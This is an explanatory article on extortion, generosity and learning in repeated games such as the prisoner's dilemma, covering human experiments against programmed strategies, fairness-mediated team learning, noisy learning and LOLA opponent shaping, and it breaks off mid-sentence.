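Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often against strong extortion lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. People pay similar prices in experiments where they can spend money to punish someone.

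### Fairness, habit or slow learning?

Too little time to learn that cooperation paid may not explain why the students cooperated less against the extortionate programs, because they had no more time against the generous ones, where the incentive was similar. In both strong treatments, each cent a student added to the program's payoff added a third of a cent to their own. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation earned a student 9.1 cents more per round against strong extortion, but only 7.7 cents more against strong generosity.

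McAvoy and colleagues used this to test whether people learn selfishly. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time against both strong programs. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the generous program and 33.3% against the extortionate one. A simulated selfish learner came to cooperate with both. A learner following the researchers' proposed rule, which also values equal payoffs, came to cooperate fully only with the generous program.

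With the mild programs, where cooperating leads to less inequality, the difference in cooperation was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.063). We would expect this if students disliked unequal payoffs, and more than half of them said afterward that equality had affected their decisions.

Simply copying the opponent's last move could produce much of the same pattern, though. The students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. Someone who always copied would end up in permanent mutual defection with an extortioner, which never cooperates after both have defected, but would cooperate with a generous program from start to finish. They wouldn't need to compare total payoffs or even notice that they were unequal.

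### When people know it is a computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with the two strong strategies and 256 students. They told half the students that their opponent would be a fixed computer program, and the other half only that their opponent would be fixed. Some games lasted at least 60 rounds and others at least 500.

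The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when students knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, students cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% of rounds against extortion and 65% against generosity. On Axelrod's scale, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous one 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have scored from mutual cooperation. The payoff lines imply that students scored about 1.65 a round against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

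Students who knew they were playing a computer but played only 60 rounds still cooperated more with the generous program than with the extortionate one, and the two programs earned about the same. Among students who didn't know, the generous program earned more in both the 60-round and 500-round games, and cooperation with the extortionate program declined over the 500 rounds. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation disappears once people know they are playing a computer, but in these data it disappeared only when those students played 500 rounds.

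Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness when they deal with a machine. Participants who knew they were playing a program may also have realized that refusing to cooperate would not change its behavior. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who never changed strategy.

### Two extortioners, and why populations favor generosity

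Two extortioners who play each other earn only P. Each strategy is set to gain more than the other, so their lines meet only where neither player gains anything above P. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. Two generous players, whose lines cross at R, earn 30 cents each.

This matters in a population where successful strategies spread. Suppose that one strongly generous player joins a population of strong extortioners. When the newcomer plays an extortioner, the extortioner earns 25 cents and the newcomer 15, which is where their lines cross. The generous player loses every match but averages 15, while the extortioners earn 25 from the newcomer and only 10 from each other. In a group of four, everyone averages 15. The generous player averages more than the extortioners in any larger group, and less in a group of two or three. In Stewart and Plotkin's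 simulations, extortion is likewise common only in very small populations.

A population can also be so generous that newcomers can replace it by cooperating with each other while taking advantage of the residents. Stewart and Plotkin proved that when payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies spread, selection never favors the replacement of a generous population of size N if the generous player's losses are at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its opponent's. This limit is close to 2 in large populations, so the mild generous program that the students faced, with a factor of 1.5, would be safe, but the strong one, with a factor of 3, would not.

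Stewart and Plotkin simulated a population that tried all kinds of memory-one strategies in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Unless the population was very small, it spent over 100 times longer near the safe generous strategies than chance would predict. Generous strategies sometimes outperformed even win-stay, lose-shift, which usually does well in such simulations.

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund argue that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution but can help cooperation emerge faster, because even a population of defectors does better by cooperating with an extortioner. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013), extortioners play a similar temporary role, moving a population from selfishness toward compliance.

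Generosity wins in these models for a different reason than it did against the students. Extortioners in a population do badly because they meet each other, whereas every extortioner in the experiment played against a human and did badly because the human wouldn't cooperate.

### Teaching an extortioner to be fair

The extortioner can instead be the learner, adjusting its extortion factor to raise its own payoff against a fixed opponent. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a fixed strategy unbending if the extortioner's payoff falls whenever it demands more.

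Generous strategies have this property. If the extortioner's factor is χ and the generous player's is g, their lines cross where the extortioner earns

[P(χ − 1) + Rχ(g − 1)] / (χg − 1).

For strong generosity, with g = 3, the formula gives these payoffs in cents:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner earns | Generous player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 |
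| 10 | 23.8 | 11.4 |

An extortioner that cares only about its own payoff should lower its factor all the way to 1, where it plays like tit-for-tat. The incentive is fairly weak at first, since lowering the factor from 10 to 3 earns it only 1.2 cents more. The incentive is stronger against a mildly generous opponent. An extortioner with a factor of 3 then earns 18.6 cents, so it would gain 11.4 cents rather than 5 by moving to a fair split.

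Tit-for-tat is a limiting case and is less effective at getting an extortioner to learn to play fairly. An extortioner earns exactly 10 against it with any extortion factor above 1, so a learner that lowers its factor in small steps earns no more until it reaches a fair split.

Chen and Fu found that every zero-determinant strategy whose line starts above the mutual-defection payoff is unbending, as long as the opponent's payoff rises with the player's own. Some strategies that fix no line are also unbending. One of these, which other researchers had found by automated search, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after it defects and the opponent cooperates. It cooperates about half the time after it cooperates and the opponent defects, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it earns 15 cents and the extortioner earns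 20.

An unbending player therefore still earns less than the extortioner until the extortioner gives way. Each would prefer that the other adapt, as in Littman and Stone's games of chicken. Chen and Fu also simulated pairs in which both players adapt, but at different speeds. The unbending player could bring about fair cooperation even when it adapted quickly, provided it stayed partly unbending.

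If T + S is less than 2P, a round in which only one player cooperates is worse for the pair than mutual defection. The line of payoffs that the extortioner enforces then extends below P, where the extortioner falls further below P than its opponent does. Chen and Fu show that under this condition win-stay, lose-shift outscores every extortioner, by a margin that grows as the extortioner demands more.

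A player first has to notice the extortion, which is hard to see in any single round. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) presents a way to detect it from a player's behaviour.

### When people are the extortioners

People try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This fits the fact that an extortioner is tempted to defect against a partner who always cooperates.

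Unequal power helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski studied groups in which one player was in a stronger position because partners could be replaced. Of the 29 players in that position, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who didn't extort. Their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1, so they lost slightly more than the extortioners gained. The players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap in earnings.

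Outside rewards can also make it harder for an unbending player to change an opponent's behavior. Becks and Milinski, in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), found that human extortioners earned less than generous players until the experiment added a bonus for being more competitive. With the bonus, the extortioners resisted their opponents' attempts to discipline them. Chen and Fu note that some opponents gave up resisting, though their occasional defections still lowered the extortioners' payoffs.

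Researchers also use these strategies to test learning programs, some of which have learned extortion on their own. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) pits learning agents against eight zero-determinant strategies, including extortioners with factors of 2, 3 and 4. With Axelrod's payoffs, a selfish learner that always cooperated with those three would earn 2.25, 1.91 and 1.71 a round, respectively, compared with 1 if it always defected.

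## A learner that pursues joint payoff and equality

The programs that played against the students could make cooperation profitable because researchers had worked out their strategies in advance. McAvoy and colleagues asked whether a player can find such a strategy by learning, while a selfish opponent is also learning. Their solution is a learner that tries to raise the players' total payoff when the two earn about the same, and otherwise tries to make their payoffs more equal. It doesn't try to raise its own payoff. In most of the games they simulated, this led a selfish opponent to an outcome that was good for both players.

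### Two selfish learners

In the simulations, both players start with random memory-one strategies, try small random changes and keep those that raise their payoffs. A run ends when neither player has accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 such pairs in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Of these, 6% ended in mutual cooperation, a few ended with the players taking turns to cooperate, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. A higher benefit makes cooperation more likely from random starting points. But when both players started from constant defection, they kept defecting at every benefit the researchers tried.

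McAvoy and colleagues proved that a learner whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1 can always find a small change that raises its payoff, unless it is already playing a best response. A learner that moves in small steps can therefore get stuck short of a best response only when some of its probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. When both players always defect, larger steps wouldn't help a selfish learner either, because constant defection is already a best response to constant defection.

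### Two goals and a tolerance

McAvoy and colleagues call their alternative fairness-mediated team learning, or FMTL. It searches for new strategies in the same way as the selfish learner but uses a different rule for accepting them. At each step, it randomly picks efficiency or fairness as its goal. It accepts a new strategy that raises the sum of the two payoffs when the goal is efficiency, or one that narrows the gap between them when the goal is fairness, even if the learner's own payoff falls.

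The probability of picking efficiency is

ω = exp(−(own payoff − opponent's payoff)² / 2σ²).

The parameter σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. In the donation game, McAvoy and colleagues set it to 0.1. The learner then always picks efficiency when the payoffs are equal, but does so 61% of the time when the gap between them is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.2, and 1% when it is 0.3. As σ increases from very small to very large values, the learner shifts from pursuing almost nothing but fairness to pursuing almost nothing but efficiency.

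### The way out of mutual defection

Suppose an FMTL learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner pursues efficiency. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and the opponent gains 2. This raises their total payoff, so the learner accepts a change that makes it cooperate occasionally. Steps are at most 0.1, so the first change can make it cooperate in up to one round in ten. At that maximum, it would earn −0.1 a round and the opponent would earn 0.2. With that gap, it almost always pursues fairness, so it accepts changes that make it cooperate less. While the opponent keeps defecting, the learner alternates between cooperating slightly more and slightly less often.

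These gifts don't give the opponent any reason to cooperate. But each accepted change can also alter how the learner would respond to cooperation. Those responses don't affect either payoff while the opponent never cooperates, so they drift at random. Eventually the learner may arrive at a strategy like this one:

| Last round (learner's move first) | Learner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
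| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Learner cooperated, opponent defected | 0 |
| Learner defected, opponent cooperated | 0.6 |
| Both defected | 0.03 |

The opponent now gains more by cooperating than by defecting. If it cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1, but the learner's probability of cooperating in the next round rises from 0.03 to 0.6, which is worth about 1.1 to the opponent. The opponent earns 0.06 a round by always defecting and would earn 0.5 by always cooperating. A selfish learner will discover this gradually, in small steps.

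At that point, the FMTL learner would be cooperating in 75% of rounds and earning 1.25, much more than its opponent. A selfish player would then have no reason to cooperate more. But for the FMTL learner, cooperating more serves both goals, because it narrows the gap between the two payoffs and raises their total. This holds until both players cooperate in every round and earn 1 each.

Two selfish learners can't take this route. Against a constant defector, any change that affects a selfish learner's payoff lowers it. The learner also rejects changes that make no difference, so its responses to cooperation never change. McAvoy and colleagues traced one escape step by step and noted that the same sequence of trial strategies would have had no effect on two selfish learners.

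The drift requires trials that change several probabilities at once. McAvoy and colleagues write their formula for a change in a single probability, but in the escape they traced, every probability in the strategy could change at once. If only one could change at a time, the learner would never accept a change to a response that doesn't yet matter, so the escape would be impossible.

More than 99% of pairs with one FMTL learner reached an approximately efficient outcome in this game. Their final strategies varied widely, and the simplest feature most of them shared was that both players always cooperated after mutual cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues also give the conditions, from earlier work on undiscounted games, under which an opponent can't gain by leaving mutual cooperation. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player who always cooperates after mutual cooperation meets them if

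p(CD) + p(DD) ≤ 1 and p(CD) + p(DC)/2 ≤ 1.

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both qualify, but a player who always cooperates doesn't.

### Why neither goal works alone

A learner that pursues only joint payoff cooperates more and more, because each act of cooperation adds 1 to that payoff. It usually ends up cooperating unconditionally, and the selfish opponent defects. The learner then gets −1 a round and the opponent gets 2.

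A learner that pursues only fairness usually reaches equal payoffs, but often with a lot of defection. Two players who both defect already earn the same, so the learner has nothing to improve. When McAvoy and colleagues combined fairness with the learner's own payoff instead of the players' total payoff, the results were much like those of two selfish learners.

A stricter version of fairness can work on its own, however. The fairness goal in FMTL compares payoffs only against the opponent's current strategy, whereas tit-for-tat equalizes the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the opponent does. A selfish opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising both equally, so it pursues efficiency in its own interest. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for discovering such strategies from experience, without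 coordinating with the opponent. The method also applies to games whose payoffs change from one situation to another.

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −2 illustrates the advantage. A selfish learner comes to cooperate with a partner that plays either tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. It does so quickly with tit-for-tat, but it can take a long time with win-stay, lose-shift, and that partner's payoff may fall in the meantime.

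### Results in other games

The 2022 simulations covered eight games. In the table, an outcome is efficient if the players' total payoff is close to the highest the game allows, and fair if they earn about the same. The FMTL learner's opponent is always selfish.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Efficient: two selfish learners | Efficient: one FMTL learner | Fair: two selfish learners | Fair: one FMTL learner |
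|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (2, 1, 0, −1) | 6% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (9, 3, 0, −1) | 5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 4, 3, 0) | 3% | 20% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt (4, 5, 2, 1) | 63% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt (3, 4, 2, 0) | 38% | 60% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift (4, 3, −1, 0) | 25% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
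| Snowdrift (9, 3, −1, 0) | over 99% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |
| Hero game (2, 1, 0, 3) | over 99% | over 99% | 32% | over 99% |

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, the players do best by taking turns defecting, which earns each an average of 4 a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Pairs with an FMTL learner found this pattern almost every time, although nobody had told the learner that it was better.

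FMTL fails most often in games where a lone cooperator lowers the players' total payoff. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, two defectors get 6 between them, but a cooperator and a defector get only 5. An FMTL learner therefore rejects the first step out of mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues proved that mutual defection can trap a player who pursues efficiency exactly when the average of S and T is no higher than P. Even two FMTL learners can get stuck there, because each changes its strategy alone. FMTL still improved the results in these games because fewer pairs reached mutual defection.

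This doesn't explain every failure. In the stag hunt with T = 4, a lone cooperator raises the total from 4 to 5, yet one pair in ten still missed the efficient outcome.

In snowdrift games, two selfish learners often settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other always defects. With T = 4, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. An FMTL learner prevents most of that loss. With T = 9, the unequal pattern already maximizes the joint payoff, so FMTL mainly changes how the payoff is divided. Its equality objective also lowers the average payoff slightly, because a few pairs settle into mutual cooperation, which still yields 3 each, instead of taking turns defecting, which averages 4.5 each.

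Similarly, in the hero game, two selfish learners often end up with payoffs of 3 and 2, while a pair with an FMTL learner takes turns and each player averages 2.5. In both games, a selfish player gains little or nothing on average from playing an FMTL learner instead of another selfish one, but it no longer risks getting the worse role.

### Would such a learner survive?

An FMTL learner accepts losses that a selfish learner would refuse, so we might expect selfish learners to replace it. McAvoy and colleagues tested this with a model in which players meet at random, learn for n steps and receive the payoff they have reached by then. Learning rules with higher average payoffs spread through the population.

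In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the outcome depends on n:

- **Fewer than about 20 steps:** selfish learning always wins. Two FMTL learners earn more than two selfish ones, but a selfish learner does better against either type. Choosing a learning rule is then itself a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Between about 20 and 60 steps:** whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over.
- **More than about 60 steps:** FMTL always wins, even if only one player in a thousand uses it at the start.

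FMTL wins even though its selfish opponent earns at least as much, on average, in every game. A rule's success depends on how much it earns across all its partners. After enough learning, an FMTL player earns close to 1 with a selfish partner, while two selfish players earn close to 0 on average. The first FMTL player in a selfish population therefore earns far more than the selfish players typically do. Similarly, a generous player can outperform a population of extortioners without ever beating one of them.

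With enough learning steps, FMTL also took over in the other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts and the snowdrift game with T = 4. In the remaining two games, selfish learners already achieve nearly the highest possible average payoff, so neither rule has much of an advantage. FMTL mainly affects inequality within pairs in those games, which the model ignores.

Each player's score is its payoff at step n, not its cumulative payoff, so the model leaves out the FMTL player's earlier losses. This omission matters little if play continues long after learning has finished, but it favors FMTL if partnerships are short.

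FMTL's advantage extends to populations in which players copy each other's strategies instead of trying out small changes. McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100 such players. Some copied strategies that raised their own payoffs, while others copied strategies that served FMTL's two goals. A selfish imitator would always have earned more by switching to FMTL. In these populations, even pursuing efficiency alone improved results for everyone, perhaps because a strategy that one player has learned can spread to the others.

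### What the learner needs, and what could beat it

McAvoy and colleagues chose a separate tolerance for most games. They tried 100 values, from 0.01 to 1, in 1,000 runs each, and usually kept the one that gave the FMTL player the highest average payoff. This gave a tolerance of 0.1 in the donation game, 0.01 in the stag hunt with T = 4, and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 9. A player facing an unfamiliar opponent couldn't run such a search first, but the paper also reports similar but worse results with a single value of 0.25 for all the main games. That value still depends on the scale of the payoffs, because the tolerance is in the same units. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the tolerance would have to be too.

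The learner must also be able to judge both players' payoffs, though only well enough to tell whether a new strategy would raise the total or narrow the gap. Unlike look-ahead methods, it doesn't need to know how the opponent learns. It does need more information than a selfish learner, which has to judge only its own payoff. If an FMTL learner misjudges the opponent's payoff, it could accept changes that make the outcome less equal.

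Equal payoffs aren't always the right target. Suppose the first player's cooperation gives the second 2, the second's gives the first 5, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1. Mutual cooperation then earns the first player 4 and the second 1. Ordinary FMTL treats this as unfair, although both give up the same amount. To fix this, McAvoy and colleagues measured fairness by how much each player's payoff would change if the two swapped strategies. With this measure, more than 99% of pairs reached the best outcome.

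The largest gap in the evidence is the range of opponents tested, since the main simulations paired FMTL with selfish learners that search in the same small steps. FMTL couldn't get a no-regret learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though FMTL's fairness objective would limit its losses.

The evolutionary contest also had only two competitors, and it left out a more coercive rule that McAvoy and colleagues describe. That rule pursues efficiency only while it earns at least twice as much as its opponent, and otherwise tries to restore that ratio. Against selfish learners in the donation game, it averaged 1.18 and they averaged 0.59. FMTL would have earned about 1. The selfish learners did worse than they would have with FMTL but much better than with each other, so they had reason to give in. Two coercive learners couldn't both earn twice as much as the other, which might limit their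 spread, as it does for extortioners.

### When it pays to respond less sharply

A learner can also influence its opponent without giving up its selfish goal, by responding less strongly to differences in payoff. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied when natural selection would favor this. Their players choose between cooperation and defection. At each step, one player compares its current payoff with what the other move would earn against the opponent's current move, and switches with probability

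1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain from switching)).

The sensitivity β measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At β = 0, the player tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. At a very high β, it switches if and only if switching gives a higher payoff.

In one of their snowdrift games, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets 0.1. Their model implies the following average payoffs for the player named in each row.

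| Player | Against β = 2 | Against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| β = 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the two types meet, the less sensitive player earns more, 0.74 against 0.63. Suppose the less sensitive player is cooperating while its opponent defects. Defecting would lower its payoff by only 0.1, and it switches with probability 0.45 when its turn comes. Both players then get nothing, and the more sensitive one usually gives in and cooperates. The less sensitive player now gets 1.5. Switching back would lower its payoff by 0.5, so it is less likely to switch. This resembles Littman and Stone's point that in chicken a player benefits from seeming too stupid to learn. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares it to a shared office kitchen, where people who care less about the mess leave the cleaning to those who care more.

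The noisy player gains mostly at its opponent's expense. It earns only 0.01 more than when both players are highly sensitive, while its opponent earns 0.10 less.

Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve, starting from zero. In this snowdrift game it rose to about 5.6 and stayed there, because neither more nor less sensitive players could do better. In most prisoner's dilemmas it kept rising. More sensitive players are better at discovering that defection earns more, so they outearn the others, and the average payoff falls as they spread.

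The exceptions are prisoner's dilemmas where defecting against a cooperator gains very little. Suppose it gains only 0.1, while cooperating with a defector loses 1. An opponent with a sensitivity of 3 then cooperates with probability 0.43 when its partner cooperates but only 0.05 when its partner defects. Occasional cooperation can make the opponent cooperative enough to outweigh the loss, so evolution can stop at a finite sensitivity.

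Some stag hunts produce two kinds of learner. In one example, sensitivity first rose to about 3, and then the population split into a group that chose almost at random and a group that nearly always played a best response. The split happens only where defection is the safer choice, so two highly sensitive players would mostly defect. A player who chooses almost at random sometimes cooperates, and a sensitive partner then does best to cooperate too. Unlike in the snowdrift game, this randomness helps both players, and the split eventually raises the population's average payoff.

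Even in games where cooperation is always the better move, sensitivity can stop rising if it starts low. A noisy player's occasional defections can give a more sensitive partner a stronger incentive to cooperate. If sensitivity starts high enough, it keeps rising.

Couto and colleagues also found finite sensitivities under four other learning rules, though not always in the same games. In their main model, players choose only single moves, so they can't adopt a strategy that rewards cooperation. In an extension where players choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, sensitivity could again keep rising, stop rising or split, depending on how much the players discounted the future.

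Responding slowly can also protect cooperation once it exists. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed large populations that had settled on generous tit-for-tat by moving a random share of the players to other strategies. In 500 simulations with varied learning rates, every player returned to fully rewarding cooperation, again because of the slowest learners. In another 500 simulations where everyone learned at the same rate, none did.

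## Anticipating the opponent's next learning step

McAvoy and colleagues' learner got selfish opponents to cooperate without any information about how those opponents learned. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), designed by Foerster and colleagues, needs that information to predict the opponent's next update and account for how the learner's own strategy will affect it. A LOLA learner pursues only its own payoff, but it comes to reward cooperation because a selfish opponent responds by cooperating more. LOLA was the first method of opponent shaping, in which a learner chooses its behavior partly to influence how the opponent learns.

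### The update

Let θ stand for the learner's parameters, such as its cooperation probabilities, and φ for the opponent's. V is the learner's payoff and W the opponent's. If the opponent learns by gradient ascent, its next step will be

Δφ = η × ∂W/∂φ,

where η is its step size. A selfish learner tries to raise V(θ, φ), its payoff against the opponent's present strategy. A LOLA learner tries to raise V(θ, φ + Δφ), its payoff after the opponent's next step. For a small step, this is approximately

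V(θ, φ) + Δφ × ∂V/∂φ.

The added part is the size of the opponent's step times the effect of that step on the learner's payoff. To find out how to change θ, the learner differentiates the whole expression, which gives three terms:

∂V/∂θ + Δφ × ∂²V/∂θ∂φ + (∂Δφ/∂θ) × ∂V/∂φ.

The first term is the ordinary selfish gradient. The second corrects it for the opponent's upcoming learning step. The third arises because Δφ itself depends on θ. The opponent's incentives depend on the learner's strategy, so the learner can change the direction of the opponent's step. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls the second term "anticipate" and the third "shape". Foerster and colleagues dropped the second term.

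### A worked example

This example uses the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and no discounting. The opponent cooperates with probability z in every round. The learner cooperates with probability x after the opponent cooperates and y after it defects. All three probabilities start at 0.5.

The learner cooperates in a fraction xz + y(1 − z) of rounds, so the average payoffs are

V = 2z − [xz + y(1 − z)] for the learner, and
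W = 2[xz + y(1 − z)] − z for the opponent.

The selfish gradient is −z for x and −(1 − z) for y, or −0.5 for each. A selfish learner would therefore lower both.

The opponent's gradient is 2(x − y) − 1, so its next step is Δz = η[2(x − y) − 1]. At the start this step is −η, so the opponent is about to cooperate less. Raising x increases Δz by 2η per unit, and raising y decreases it by the same amount. Each unit increase in z raises the learner's payoff by 2 − (x − y), which is 2 at the start. Multiplying these effects gives an initial shaping term of 2 × 2η = 4η for x and −4η for y.

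The two terms sum to −0.5 + 4η for x and −0.5 − 4η for y. If η is above 0.125, x rises while y falls, and the learner moves toward tit-for-tat. With the "anticipate" term included, the threshold would be 0.1, because rewarding cooperation reduces the learner's payoff by less if the opponent is about to cooperate less often.

The next table shows the process with η = 0.4, which is also the opponent's real step size, and a learner step size of 0.1. Any probability that would fall below 0 or rise above 1 is set to that limit.

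| Updates so far | Learner's x | Learner's y | Opponent's z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| about 50 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The opponent at first stops cooperating altogether. Meanwhile, the learner keeps raising x, since promising to reward cooperation does not lower its own payoff against a constant defector. By the time the opponent has stopped cooperating, the gap between x and y has passed 1/2, above which the opponent gets a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, so it starts cooperating again.

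Once the opponent cooperates every time, keeping the promise only reduces the learner's payoff, so the learner lowers x to 0.75. It then earns 1.25 a round and the opponent earns 0.5, which is a mild form of extortion. If the learner assumes that the opponent's step size is 0.5 or more, x goes to 1 and both earn 1. A LOLA learner is therefore more generous when it expects the opponent to respond strongly, but its update rule does not aim for an equal split.

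The same strategy would not move a no-regret learner, which defects whatever its opponent does.

### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, both players had full memory-one strategies and a discount factor of 0.96. They played the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The figures below add the 2 back, so mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Each figure is the average payoff per round to the learner named on the left.

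| Learner | Against a selfish learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Two selfish learners got almost nothing, while two LOLA learners got nearly everything that mutual cooperation offers. When a LOLA learner played a selfish one, it gained about one and a half times as much as its opponent, but the selfish learner still did far better than it would have with another selfish learner. Against either type of opponent, a player earns more by using LOLA than by learning selfishly.

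Most LOLA pairs learned something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA pairs and 21% for selfish pairs. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with the selfish pairs' average payoff of almost zero, so the measure probably counts partial matches, such as a constant defector answering defection with defection. The payoffs are better evidence, and Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar ones when they reran the experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, with averages of 0.96 for LOLA pairs and 0.02 for selfish pairs.

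These results use exact gradients, which a player can calculate only if it knows both strategies and the payoffs. Foerster and colleagues also derived a version that estimates the gradients from 4,000 sampled games per update. Pairs using this version averaged 0.83.

If LOLA can exploit a selfish learner, a learner that expects to face LOLA might exploit it in turn. To test this, Foerster and colleagues built second-order LOLA, which predicts that its opponent will make a LOLA update. Against an ordinary LOLA learner it earned 0.83, less than the 0.96 that ordinary LOLA would have earned, so further levels of prediction weren't justified, at least in this game. The test covered only opponents that follow gradients, and the researchers expected that an opponent searching more widely for weaknesses might find some.

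In a tournament against four older learning rules, including two kinds of Q-learner, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Matching pennies and the Coin Game

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The players can't both gain by cooperating, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

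In matching pennies, when one selfish learner drifts toward heads, the other learns to exploit that, the first then switches, and the cycle continues. LOLA learners settled on the equilibrium in almost 99% of cases, and the standard deviation of their payoffs was 0.02, compared with 0.37 for selfish learners. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner avoids exploiting a small lapse because that would make it exploitable at the opponent's next step. In the tournament, though, LOLA finished only around the middle in matching pennies.

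The Coin Game tests whether the method works when cooperation takes more than a single move. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. A player takes the coin by moving onto it, and a new one then appears elsewhere. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Taking every coin within reach is equivalent to defecting, and leaving the other player's coins alone is equivalent to cooperating.

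If a share s of all coins goes to the player of the matching color, the two players together gain 2s − 1 points per coin. If both players grab every coin they can, s = 1/2 and they gain nothing on average.

The strategies in this game are neural networks with memory. Selfish learners picked up coins regardless of color. LOLA learners took their own color about 80% of the time, which by the formula yields 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1. When they could not read the opponent's network and had to fit a model to its observed moves, the share fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin. The fitted model adds noise to the shaping term and can't recover the opponent's parameters, because many different parameter settings produce the same behavior.

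### How far ahead to look

The step size η in LOLA's formula is the one the learner assumes its opponent uses, and it may differ from the real one. Hutter varied η in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while keeping the players' real step size at 1. Mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome when η was between about 1 and 10. With much smaller values, the shaping term is negligible and both players defect like selfish learners. With much larger values, the learner extrapolates too far from the opponent's current gradient, which would change along the way.

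In Hutter's main experiments, the players play only one round, but each can predict the other's move before choosing its own. When two selfish learners began as near-perfect reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation started to decay after a few hundred updates, as each drifted toward cooperating unconditionally. Two LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates, because the shaping term counteracts this drift.

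In chicken, a LOLA learner could use its assumed step size to gain at its opponent's expense. Hutter's payoffs were 30 each for mutual cooperation, −30 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 40 for the defector and 0 for the player who gave in. A learner that assumed a step size of 3 averaged 33 against one that assumed 1, which averaged about 10. It did even better against opponents that assumed 10 or 30. But two learners that both assumed 3 averaged about 21 each, only slightly more than the average of 20 for two selfish learners, one of which always gives in.

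A worse outcome occurred in chicken, where two LOLA learners using the first-order formula with a large assumed step size both defected for good. Each defects because its formula predicts that the other will respond by giving in. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports the same mutual defection, and shows that it disappears when the learner exactly calculates its payoff after the opponent's step instead of approximating it.

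### Pushing too hard

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that LOLA can also ruin an outcome that selfish learners would have reached without trouble. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose two riders face in opposite directions. The riders pedal with efforts u and v, and their payoffs are

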